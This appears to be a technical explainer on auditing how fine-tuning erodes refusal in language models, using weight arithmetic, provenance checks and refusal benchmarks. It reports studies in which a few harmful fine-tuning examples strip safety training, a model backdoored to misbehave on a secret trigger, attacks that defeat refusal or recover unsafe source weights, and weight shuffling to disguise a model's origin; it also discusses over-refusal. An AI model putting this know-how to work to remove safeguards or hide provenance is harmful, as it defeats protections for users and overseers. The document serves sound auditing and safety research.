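# Measuring Lost Refusal Behaviour in Fine-Tuned Language Models by Weight Interpolation and Extrapolation

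## Fine-tuning, refusal and arithmetic on weights

A large language model takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. It computes these probabilities from the text using billions of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the model gives more probability to the text its trainers want. A checkpoint is a set of weights saved at one stage of training. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run the model, train it further, or do arithmetic directly on its weights.

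Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset and for a narrow purpose, such as improving answers to medical questions or matching a company's tone of voice. Most chat models already tend to refuse harmful requests before they are fine-tuned, and fine-tuning can weaken this tendency even when nobody intends it to. One way to study the loss is by weight interpolation and extrapolation. Researchers take the weights from before and after fine-tuning, build new models at other points on the straight line through them, and measure how often each model refuses.

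### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so storing the change takes as much space as storing the model. A fine-tuned copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, took up 350 gigabytes. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, a now very common method that trains far fewer parameters. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. B is initially zero, so training starts from exactly the original model. In one GPT-3 set-up, this method reduced the saved file to about 35 megabytes.

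After training, the owner can add the correction BA, multiplied by a fixed scale factor s, to the frozen matrix. The result, W = W₀ + sBA, is a checkpoint of the original size and shape. An auditor can therefore add and subtract the weights of LoRA models as with fully fine-tuned ones, though the two kinds may differ in how smoothly their behaviour changes as the weights are interpolated or extrapolated.

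### Where refusal comes from

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, teaches a model only to predict the next token in a vast body of text, with no particular training to decline anything. Models learn to refuse mostly in later stages. The stages can be examined separately in OLMo 3, an open family of models, because the Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint after each one. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists four checkpoints for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model: the pretrained model, one after supervised fine-tuning (imitating sample answers), one after direct preference optimization, or DPO (learning from pairs of better and worse answers), and the final release.

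Safety examples are a small part of this training data. According to the breakdown in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), supervised fine-tuning used 2.1 million examples and DPO used 150,000 pairs. CoCoNot, a dataset categorised as safety, supplied 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs. A typical safety example pairs a harmful query with a refusal. Training on such examples also causes over-refusal, in which a model declines innocent requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes this to the model learning to react to harmless phrases that happened to occur in the harmful training queries.

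Even so, the training works. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the OLMo 3 checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time and the final Instruct model 3.9%. The rate was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose after DPO, and fell only part of the way back in the last stage. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the gap between the supervised checkpoint and the final one was wider, at 4.8% against 9.8%.

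*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argued that standard safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. If so, this may be one reason refusal is fragile, because a modest shift in the odds of opening with "I can't" can change the rest of the answer. The shallowness seems to come from the training method rather than from language models as such. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training schedule suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO, summed over the answer, and the effect persisted well past the opening words.

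### How later training weakens it

The best-known early evidence comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The study tested two safety-trained chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on the same 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning. There were thirty instructions for each of eleven categories of use that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share of answers that received a 5, the most harmful grade.

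| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The top rows show that a little deliberate effort was enough to undo extensive safety training. The lower rows matter more to an auditor, because Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary collections of helpful answers and the people who train on them usually mean no harm. The "before" figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo range from 1.8% to 5.5% for the same model, because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Comparing two checkpoints is therefore meaningful only if the prompts stay fixed.

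The effect also appears in newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight newer chat models, all on benign data. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. These included all 21 LoRA runs that trained the seven main models on Alpaca, where the median rise was 22 points. Training on school mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly left refusal intact, except in OLMo-2-13B, whose refusal rate fell by 23 to 35 points after training on the mathematics. Full fine-tuning weakened refusal more than LoRA did. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before training and 53.5% to 84.4% after full fine-tuning on instruction-style data.

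Harmful compliance also varied by a median of 5 points, and in one case by 26, between runs that differed only in their random seed. Lost refusal measured in a single fine-tuned checkpoint therefore does not show how much refusal fine-tuning on that dataset usually removes.

It is not settled why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal. Qi and colleagues suggested two causes: the model forgets its safety training, and being helpful conflicts with being harmless. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the weakening as a learned shift from refusing to complying that can spread beyond the training examples. They found that ordinary benign data did comparatively modest damage.

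### Three checkpoints and a line

The notation covers three checkpoints. The pretrained model, θ_pre, is the model after next-token training and before any instruction or safety training. The reference model, θ_ref, is the safety-trained checkpoint from which fine-tuning started. The fine-tuned model, θ_ft, is the one being audited. Each θ is the full list of a checkpoint's weights, billions of numbers in a fixed order.

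The reference model need not be a developer's final release. If someone fine-tuned OLMo 3's supervised checkpoint, an auditor who used the final Instruct model as the reference would overstate the starting unsafe-answer rate on AILuminate by 5 points.

Subtracting the reference from the fine-tuned model, parameter by parameter, gives the weight difference:

τ = θ_ft − θ_ref

A single number, the coefficient α, then picks out a model on the line through both:

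θ(α) = θ_ref + ατ

At α = 0 the result is the reference model, and at α = 1 it is the fine-tuned model. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two. Values above 1 extrapolate forward, adding more of the change that fine-tuning made, while values below 0 extrapolate backward, applying the reverse of that change. The calculation is multiplication and addition, done once for each weight, and involves no training.

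Suppose, for example, that a model has two parameters, with θ_ref = (2.0, −1.0) and θ_ft = (2.4, −1.6), so that τ = (0.4, −0.6). The model multiplies its input by the first parameter and the result by the second, as two one-parameter layers would. For an input of 1, its output is the product of the two parameters.

| α | θ(α) | Actual output | Straight-line guess from α = 0 and α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
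| −0.5 | (1.8, −0.7) | −1.26 | −1.08 |
| 0 | (2.0, −1.0) | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| 0.5 | (2.2, −1.3) | −2.86 | −2.92 |
| 1 | (2.4, −1.6) | −3.84 | −3.84 |
| 1.5 | (2.6, −1.9) | −4.94 | −4.76 |

Equal steps in the weights do not produce equal steps in the output. A straight line through the two known outputs is off by 0.06 halfway between them and by 0.18 half a step beyond either one. A real model stacks dozens of layers with non-linear functions in between, so its behaviour may curve far more than this, or hardly at all in some stretches, and the formula does not determine which.

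### Where the arithmetic came from

Researchers had been averaging the weights of related networks for some years before *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) turned the practice into a general toolkit. They had found that a model partway between a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version tends to work well, with accuracy on the new task rising steadily toward the fine-tuned end. The 2022 paper also extrapolated beyond the two models. It called the difference between fine-tuned and pretrained weights a task vector, τ, and showed that adding such vectors can combine skills and subtracting one can remove a skill. An audit of lost refusal measures the difference from the reference model instead, because a difference measured from the pretrained weights, θ_pre, would include the safety training itself.

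Their toxicity experiment comes closest to refusal because it subtracts an unwanted behaviour. They first fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2 to be toxic, using online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8 out of 1. Then they subtracted the resulting weight difference from the original GPT-2, at strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In the notation above, this is backward extrapolation from α = 0 to α = −1. They generated 1,000 texts from each model, using a provocative opening line, and ran them through an automatic toxicity detector. To check that the model still worked, they measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. They reported the largest strength that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original model's.

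| GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic weight difference subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random change of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to get worse at predicting toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |

A random change of the same size as τ had no effect, which is important evidence that the direction of τ held something specific to toxicity. The last row shows why counting bad outputs is not enough to evaluate a model made by manipulating weights. That model produced no toxic text, which would have ranked it best, but only because it could no longer produce text at all.

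Moving forward by one full τ raised toxicity by 52 points, while moving backward lowered it by only 4 because the starting rate was below 5%. The backward result therefore confirms the direction but barely indicates how much toxicity fine-tuning had added. Subtraction had an even weaker effect in smaller models, reducing toxic texts from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small, where the random change alone had reduced them to 3.2%.

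Toxicity is a general tendency in a model's output, but proper refusal requires a model to decline some requests and answer others. This difference could matter a good deal. Ilharco and colleagues worked with a model that had no safety training, and they restricted the method to models of identical architecture that descend from the same pretrained weights. Their experiment makes it reasonable to measure refusal along the line through two models' weights, but an auditor can't predict from it how refusal will vary along that line.

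### The auditor's question

An auditor with both checkpoints can measure lost refusal without any arithmetic on weights, by subtracting θ_ft's refusal rate from θ_ref's. The refusal rate is the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that a model declines. The question is whether testing extrapolated models, at α = 1.5 or α = −0.5, gives the auditor any information about lost refusal that testing the two original models does not.

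Tests of the two checkpoints can miss lost refusal behaviour, so there is some reason to hope that extrapolation would reveal more. Qi and colleagues trained one model to misbehave only when a request contained a secret trigger. On the plain test instructions, 4.2% of its answers received the worst grade, only slightly more than the original model's 1.8%. With the trigger, 63.3% did. Even without a hidden trigger, a fine-tuned model might still refuse every test prompt but by a smaller margin, which moving further along τ might eliminate.

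The objection is that nobody trained the model at α = 1.5 or will deploy it. If it stops refusing, the cause may be a weakness already present at α = 1 or the extrapolation from α = 1 to α = 1.5. Interpreting the result requires knowing which, and the refusal curve, which plots the refusal rate against α, cannot show this on its own.

### Three meanings of "removed"

People who say that fine-tuning has removed a model's refusal may mean that the model refuses less, that its weights have moved against some safety direction, or that it no longer recognises harm internally. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true while another is false.

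A claim that a model refuses less describes its behaviour on a particular set of prompts, asked in a particular way. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a medical fine-tune of Llama-2-7b-Chat that complied with none of 100 harmful prompts when asked plainly. The same model had an attack score of 31 under an automated attack that searches for text to defeat refusal, a weakness that did not show up with the plain prompts.

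The claim about weights needs a direction to measure against. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) used the difference between the weights of an aligned model and those of an unaligned counterpart (a safety vector, δ_safe). They hypothesised that LoRA updates that stray from this direction cause the loss of safety, and projecting those updates back onto it kept harmfulness low in their tests. But the difference between a chat model and its pretrained version reflects everything the chat model learned, including manners and formatting, so movement against it does not by itself show that refusal has been lost.

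The evidence suggests that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests internally, even when they no longer refuse them. Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to all 138 fine-tuned models. At the last token of the request, the probe separated the two kinds almost perfectly in every model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusal had weakened, compared with 87% in the others. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that the internal judgement of harm also barely changed in models deliberately trained to accept harmful instructions.

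Chhabra and colleagues edited the weights of the medical fine-tune to strengthen the original model's refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing requests. The attack score fell from 31 to 4, so the fine-tuned model could evidently still use that direction.

A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model acts on it. Cao and colleagues' probe also kept a median of only 84% of its separation on requests from unfamiliar sources in the models with weakened refusal. Still, a model that no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones needs a different repair from one that still does but answers the harmful ones anyway. Both models can have the same refusal rate, so Cao and colleagues recommend reporting the probe's reading beside it.

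## Choosing the checkpoints and confirming that they are related

The formula θ(α) = θ_ref + ατ gives a result for any two checkpoints of the same shape, even if they are unrelated. Before testing models on the line, an auditor therefore needs good evidence that the fine-tuned model descends from the reference model, as well as both sets of weights in a usable form.

### Who can get the weights

Access to a model's weights depends mostly on how the developer released it. As Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, anyone can download an open-weight model, while developers generally offer closed models only through an interface they control. Some of these interfaces let customers fine-tune a closed model, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo this way, so they could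 compare its answers before and after fine-tuning but could not compute τ. Only the developer, or an auditor given access by the developer, can compute τ for a closed model.

Sometimes only the reference model is public. For example, a hospital might fine-tune an open-weight model and keep the resulting weights private. The auditor can then download the reference model but needs the hospital's cooperation to use the fine-tuned weights in the subtraction.

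The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks full-access audits among the two most important techniques for managing these risks, because auditors cannot assess the effects of modifying a model from its inputs and outputs alone. An auditor without the weights can still learn something about a model's ancestry. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) recovers family trees from the probabilities that models assign to chosen texts. This may establish which model came from which, but the auditor would still need both models' weights to calculate the difference between them.

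### Making the two checkpoints comparable

The checkpoints need the same architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. They also need the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because a model stores a row of weights for each token. If row 5,000 stands for "cat" in one model and "tax" in the other, subtracting the rows compares two different words instead of measuring the effect of fine-tuning. People who fine-tune a model sometimes add a few tokens that the reference model lacks. The auditor can hold the rows for those tokens fixed at their fine-tuned values, but should report this. The auditor should also use the same chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, for every model on the line.

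Numerical precision is easier to overlook. Developers often publish weights as 16-bit numbers, and in the common bfloat16 format, values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If fine-tuning moves a bfloat16 weight near 0.02 by only 0.00005, saving the result in the same format rounds the weight back to its original value, and that entry of τ becomes zero.

*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) measured how much of the effect of retraining is lost when a model's weights are read in 16-bit precision. After Qwen3-8B was briefly retrained on eight examples, the 16-bit reading lost 81% of the measured change in token probabilities at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but only 2% at 10⁻⁵. Light fine-tuning is thus the most vulnerable to rounding. The number of rounded weights did not predict behaviour on its own, so an auditor can't correct for the loss by counting the zeros in τ.

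To fix this, the auditor should ask for the checkpoint in the precision used for training and do the arithmetic in 32-bit numbers. With LoRA, the auditor should ask for the two thin matrices, B and A, themselves. A model on the line is then W₀ + αsBA, and the auditor can scale the correction without first rounding the sum.

Some reference models have no full-precision version. According to the README for *gpt oss*, OpenAI post-trained these open-weight models with the mixture-of-experts weights already in a 4-bit format. Those weights make up most of the weights in the layers, and an auditor has to expand them to ordinary numbers before subtracting. If someone fine-tunes such a model and then compresses it to 4 bits again, much of τ may be rounding error.

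### Published records and the size of the difference

The natural place to start is the model card, the description that accompanies a model on a site such as Hugging Face and often names its parent. But *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found most models in public repositories too poorly documented to attribute, and *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. Casper and colleagues looked at the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, and none mentioned any technique for tracing provenance.

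The auditor can check the record against the weights. For each layer, the auditor divides the norm of the difference by the norm of the reference layer, ‖τ_ℓ‖ / ‖θ_ref,ℓ‖, where the norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. Two uncorrelated layers with equal norms give a ratio of √2, about 1.41. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a true descendant should give a far smaller ratio. A single layer with a ratio near 1.4 among others near 0.01 would suggest that somebody replaced or retrained that layer.

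No fixed cut-off works for every pair, however, because a true descendant's weights can be far from the original model's. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compare the distance between two models with the distances they get after shuffling one model's internal units, whose order is arbitrary. They shuffle the units 99 times and measure the distance to the other model each time. If the two models had independent origins, the original order should be no closer than the shuffled ones. If the original order gives a smaller distance than all 99 shuffles, the p-value is 0.01, the lowest that 99 shuffles allow. The table shows their results for eight models compared with Llama 2 7B, Meta's 2023 pretrained model.

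| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Descendant? | Difference in outputs (log scale, lower is closer) | p-value from weight distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | No | −11.10 | 0.98 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.75 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.1 | No | −10.40 | 0.63 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | −8.38 | 0.26 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | 0.01 |
| CodeLlama 7B | Yes | −10.62 | 0.01 |
| Orca 2 7B | Yes | −10.34 | 0.01 |
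| Llemma 7B | Yes | −10.24 | 0.01 |

The weight test separated the two groups perfectly, even though Llemma had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. The outputs did not separate them, because the original LLaMA, which Meta trained separately, matched Llama 2 more closely than any of the four real descendants did. Similar answers are therefore poor evidence of descent. An auditor could also easily pick the wrong parent from a model's name, since Vicuna 1.1 comes from LLaMA and Vicuna 1.5 from Llama 2.

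The check can be sharper for LoRA models because a merged LoRA correction has rank at most r, so it changes each weight matrix along no more than r independent directions. If r is 16 and the matrix is 4,096 × 4,096, subtracting the right reference should leave about 16 directions that stand out from faint rounding noise, while subtracting the wrong one leaves thousands. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) used a version of this check on image generators in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*. They mixed a descendant of Stable Diffusion 1.4 into a set of models from version 1.5 and could identify it because its difference from each of the others had full rank. This is useful because neighbouring releases of a model can be easy to confuse. The check does not work for full fine-tuning, where even the right reference may leave a full-rank difference.

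### Parents and siblings

A small distance between two models' weights shows that they are related but not how. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested more than 110 pairs of open-weight models and found that existing weight-based measures all gave high scores to models from the same pretrained parent. Such measures are not enough for an audit of lost refusal, because the supposed reference may be a sibling of the audited model. If fine-tuning changed the parent's weights by u₁ to produce the sibling and by u₂ to produce the audited model, the difference between the two is u₂ − u₁. Moving forward along this difference adds the audited model's fine-tuning change and removes the sibling's, so any lost refusal could come from either.

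The distance between two models can't show which is the parent, because it is the same in both directions. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) add a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. The weight changes from a parent to two of its children are usually nearly orthogonal. The changes from one child to the parent and to the other child partly coincide, because both include undoing the first child's fine-tuning. If the two children's changes from the parent are orthogonal and equal in size, the cosine of the angle between the changes is 0 when measured from the parent and 1/√2, about 0.71, when measured from either child.

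Li and colleagues tested 176 language model checkpoints from 16 families and found averages of 0.02 at the parent and 0.55 at the child. Choosing the end with the lower value identified the parent in 95.3% of decisions with one witness, and averaging over every available witness raised accuracy to about 99%. Telling a parent–child pair from a pair of siblings was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. The method tends to fail when two fine-tuning runs change the weights in similar directions, or when the audited model's change is much smaller than the witness's, as could well happen with a lightly fine-tuned model. The researchers took their correct answers from Hugging Face's published records, so any mistakes in those records affect the measured accuracy.

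Some models have no single parent because people often merge the weights of several fine-tuned models, for example by averaging them. Casper and colleagues list mixed ancestry as a problem that current methods do not address. The witness test can usually show that a merged model descends from the ancestor its source models share, but it does not identify the source models. An auditor could still subtract that ancestor's weights, but τ would then combine the changes from several fine-tuning runs.

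### Identical behaviour, different weights

Two models can also give exactly the same answers while having very different weights. For example, suppose a small network has two hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input by one weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and then multiplies by a second weight. The network adds the two units' outputs.

| Network | First weights | Second weights | Output for an input of 1 |
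|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | (2, −1) | −1 |
| B: A with its units swapped | (3, 1) | (−1, 2) | −1 |
| C: A with its first unit rescaled | (10, 3) | (0.2, −1) | −1 |
| Halfway between A and B | (2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 |
| Halfway between A and C | (5.5, 3) | (1.1, −1) | 3.05 |

A, B and C give the same output on every input, so a sensible measure of behavioural change should be zero. Yet the weight differences are large, and the networks halfway along them behave quite differently. An auditor who interpolated between real models in this way might see refusal collapse at α = 0.5 and blame the fine-tuning, when the cause was only the order of the units.

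Hidden units can be reordered in large language models too. Zhu and colleagues prove that reordering them consistently in the feed-forward layers of Llama-type models leaves every output unchanged. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes a broader symmetry in the attention layers, where one matrix of a pair can be multiplied by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse without changing the output.

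Fine-tuning normally keeps the reference model's units in their original order. Mismatched units therefore suggest that the models had separate origins or that somebody rearranged one of them, perhaps to hide where it came from. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, simulated such a disguise by shuffling the feed-forward units in the official chat or instruction versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The cosine similarity between each model's weights and those of its pretrained parent fell by 0.93 to 0.99, where identical weights score 1.

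Shuffling the hidden units doesn't affect their own measure. It multiplies the matrices on either side of the hidden units, so any reordering P cancels out: (W_out Pᵀ)(P W_in) = W_out W_in. It then removes a component that all trained networks of this kind tend to share and compares the rest. Compared with Llama 2 7B, its chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna 0.996, while seven independently trained models of the same architecture scored at most 0.0004. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Swapping the two models doesn't change the score, so it can't show which came first.

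An auditor who finds a high score of this kind but almost no ordinary similarity should suspect that the units have been reordered, and must match them up again before subtracting any weights. Successful matching does not by itself prove that one model descends from the other. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) realigned two image models trained independently from scratch and could then interpolate between them.

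### The choice of anchor changes the answer

The amount of lost refusal depends on which checkpoint the auditor starts from, and official instruction-tuned releases vary a great deal in how often they refuse harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of requests in a harmful-request benchmark. A model fine-tuned from it can lose at most about 30 percentage points of refusal on those requests, so a small loss might mean only that the original checkpoint refused few of them to begin with.

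Using the pretrained model as the anchor would be a bigger mistake, because pretrained models also refuse some harmful requests and so are not a zero point for refusal. On 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, the pretrained versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% on average, against 90% for their chat versions. If a fine-tuned model refused 70%, it would have lost 20 points of refusal relative to a chat model at 90%, but gained 22 relative to a pretrained model at 48%.

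These rates are rough because the scoring relied on stock openings such as "I cannot", which can miss refusals worded differently, and because pretrained models are very sensitive to the prompt. Pythia 12B, an older pretrained model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". It refused all of them when the prompt first described a helpful and polite AI assistant, though many of these refusals amounted to saying that it lacked the ability to help.

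It is also disputed whether the three models were purely pretrained. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write some of Qwen2's pretraining text, and added instruction data. It may have done something similar for Qwen 1.5, but has not published enough detail to tell. Google filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. These models also came out after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the web text they were trained on may have included ChatGPT's refusals.

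LLaMA 1 is the best evidence against this explanation, because Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT came out and the model still refused about half of the requests. This result led one critic who had blamed the newer models' training data to withdraw the objection. But LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, and some were only statements that the model did not understand. Removing the chat model's refusal direction from the pretrained model's activations almost eliminated refusal in Qwen and Gemma, which suggests that chat training had strengthened an existing mechanism, but the same intervention did not work in LLaMA 1. It seems safe to conclude that a pretrained model's refusal rate is not zero, though the reason probably differs from model to model.

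### When the reference model is missing

Sometimes the auditor has no choice of anchor. A company might take a public pretrained model, give it safety training in private, fine-tune the result for customers and release only the last checkpoint. The auditor then has θ_pre and θ_ft but not θ_ref. The difference between the two available checkpoints is a sum:

θ_ft − θ_pre = (θ_ref − θ_pre) + (θ_ft − θ_ref)

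The first bracket is the change made by alignment, which here means all the training between the pretrained model and the reference, and the second is τ. Suppose that one weight changes by 5 in total. Alignment may have added 6 and fine-tuning subtracted 1, or alignment may have added 9 and fine-tuning subtracted 4. Fine-tuning reversed a sixth of the alignment change in the first case and nearly half in the second, but both cases give the same pretrained and fine-tuned checkpoints.

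The same is true of every weight. Any proposed θ_ref gives two changes that add up to the observed total, so no calculation on these two checkpoints alone can identify the correct θ_ref, even with more computing power or a better benchmark. Refusal scores have the same problem. If the pretrained model refuses 48% of requests and the fine-tuned model refuses 70%, the reference may have refused 75% or 95%.

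The auditor also can't expect to find the lost θ_ref on the straight line through θ_pre and θ_ft. The line passes through θ_ref only if fine-tuning moved the weights exactly along the direction of the alignment change, forward or back, which is extremely unlikely in a space with billions of dimensions. A point on the line with a high refusal rate is therefore a new model, and the auditor has no grounds for treating it as the lost reference.

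How much a third checkpoint helps depends on which model it is. The reference model is enough to solve the problem. A second model fine-tuned from the same reference adds an equation but also an unknown, its own fine-tuning change. Subtracting one fine-tuned model from the other cancels the alignment change and leaves only the difference between their fine-tuning changes.

Two successive checkpoints from the same fine-tuning run, θ₁ and θ₂, look more promising. If training moved in a straight line, the reference lies somewhere behind them:

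θ_ref = θ₁ − c(θ₂ − θ₁)

The length of the step back, c, is unknown. If a weight was 7 at the first checkpoint and 8 at the second, it started at 6 if c is 1 and at 4 if c is 3. Li and colleagues' witness method put the checkpoints in the right order in all five fine-tuning chains they tested, but the order does not determine c. A training log helps somewhat. If the developer saved the checkpoints after 100 and 200 steps and the weights moved at a constant rate, c is 1. But the learning rate usually changes during training and the path bends, so equal numbers of steps may not cover equal distances.

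Choosing the c that gives the model with the most refusal would be circular, since the reference model's refusal rate is one of the two numbers the auditor needs. It would also tend to exaggerate the loss.

### Recovering a reference from its descendants

With enough LoRA descendants, researchers can sometimes recover the missing weights, because the low rank of each correction provides information that two checkpoints lack. Horwitz and colleagues did this with a method called Spectral DeTuning, which needs several models that started from the same source, each with its LoRA correction already merged. For each weight matrix, the method estimates a single shared matrix from which every descendant differs only by a low-rank correction. It starts with the average of the descendants, then alternates between estimating the corrections and improving the estimate of the shared matrix. One descendant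 would not be enough, because subtracting any low-rank matrix from it would give an equally valid candidate.

The researchers tested the method on Mistral-7B, using 12 descendants made by supervised fine-tuning and, separately, 8 made by DPO. They measured the squared error in the recovered weights on a logarithmic scale, where each step of 1 is a factor of ten.

| Estimate of the source weights | Error, 12 supervised descendants | Error, 8 DPO descendants |
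|---|---|---|
| One of the descendants | −8.7 | −9.9 |
| Average of the descendants | −9.3 | −10.8 |
| Spectral DeTuning | −16.5 | −22.1 |

Simple averaging reduced the error about four- to sevenfold, whereas Spectral DeTuning reduced it by a factor of tens of millions or more. The recovered models also gave answers very similar to the original's. Five descendants were enough for the image models in the study.

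Horwitz and colleagues presented the method as an attack, because the recovered source could be a model without safety training. An auditor could use the same method to recover a safety-trained reference that its developer has withdrawn, if people had made enough LoRA models from it. The method recovers the checkpoint that the LoRA models share as their source, so the auditor gets θ_pre if they all started from θ_pre. The auditor first has to remove models that came from another source, which the rank check makes possible. Horwitz and colleagues did not attempt full fine-tuning, which they thought was probably the hardest case.

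They also knew of no defence at the time. *LoREnc* (2026) has since proposed one, which encrypts foundation models and their LoRA adapters. In its tests, the error in the weights recovered by Spectral DeTuning stayed high even with many adapters. An auditor who needs a reference protected in this way would have to get it from the developer.

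## Measuring refusal at each checkpoint

To plot a refusal curve, an auditor runs the same test on every model on the line, so that only the weights differ. The auditor should finalize the test before seeing any results. The test needs harmful requests, harmless requests, a fixed system prompt, fixed decoding settings, a way of scoring the answers, and a check that the answers make sense.

### Harmful and harmless requests

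Harmful requests usually come from public benchmarks. Cao and colleagues used 720 from AdvBench and HarmBench, along with 720 harmless requests from ordinary instruction datasets. They kept the harmless requests out of all their training sets. An auditor who can see the fine-tuning data should search it for the test requests, because a model may have memorised the answers to them.

Without a set of harmless requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer 1,000 harmless instructions with one fixed refusal. The resulting model refused all 520 harmful requests in their test, but also all 200 ordinary instructions, using the same sentence every time. Some of the harmless requests should resemble harmful ones, since models are most likely to over-refuse those. The benchmark XSTest has 250 safe prompts of this kind, such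 as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines the two refusal rates using signal detection theory, a statistical model of yes-or-no decisions. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F is the share of harmless ones, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A high d′ means refusals fall mostly on the harmful requests, and a high c means the model seldom refuses anything. In the invented example below, both fine-tuned models have lost 18 points of refusal.

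| Model | Harmful requests refused (H) | Harmless requests refused (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 98% | 5% | 3.70 | −0.20 |
| Fine-tuned A | 80% | 0.2% | 3.72 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuned B | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

Model A distinguishes harmful from harmless requests as well as the reference does, but it refuses less readily. Model B's refusals have become less selective. An auditor who tested only harmful requests could not tell the two models apart.

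### Decoding settings

The system prompt and chat template have to stay the same at every checkpoint. The decoding method is harder to choose. Many studies use greedy decoding, in which the model always produces its most probable next token. This gives one answer per request, but it doesn't show how close the model came to answering differently.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to reduce noise. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1. Sampling gives an average score of 67%. Greedy decoding gives 75%, because it turns every chance above one half into a certainty. An auditor who wants to know how often the model will refuse users should therefore sample several responses to each request at the temperature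 those users will use.

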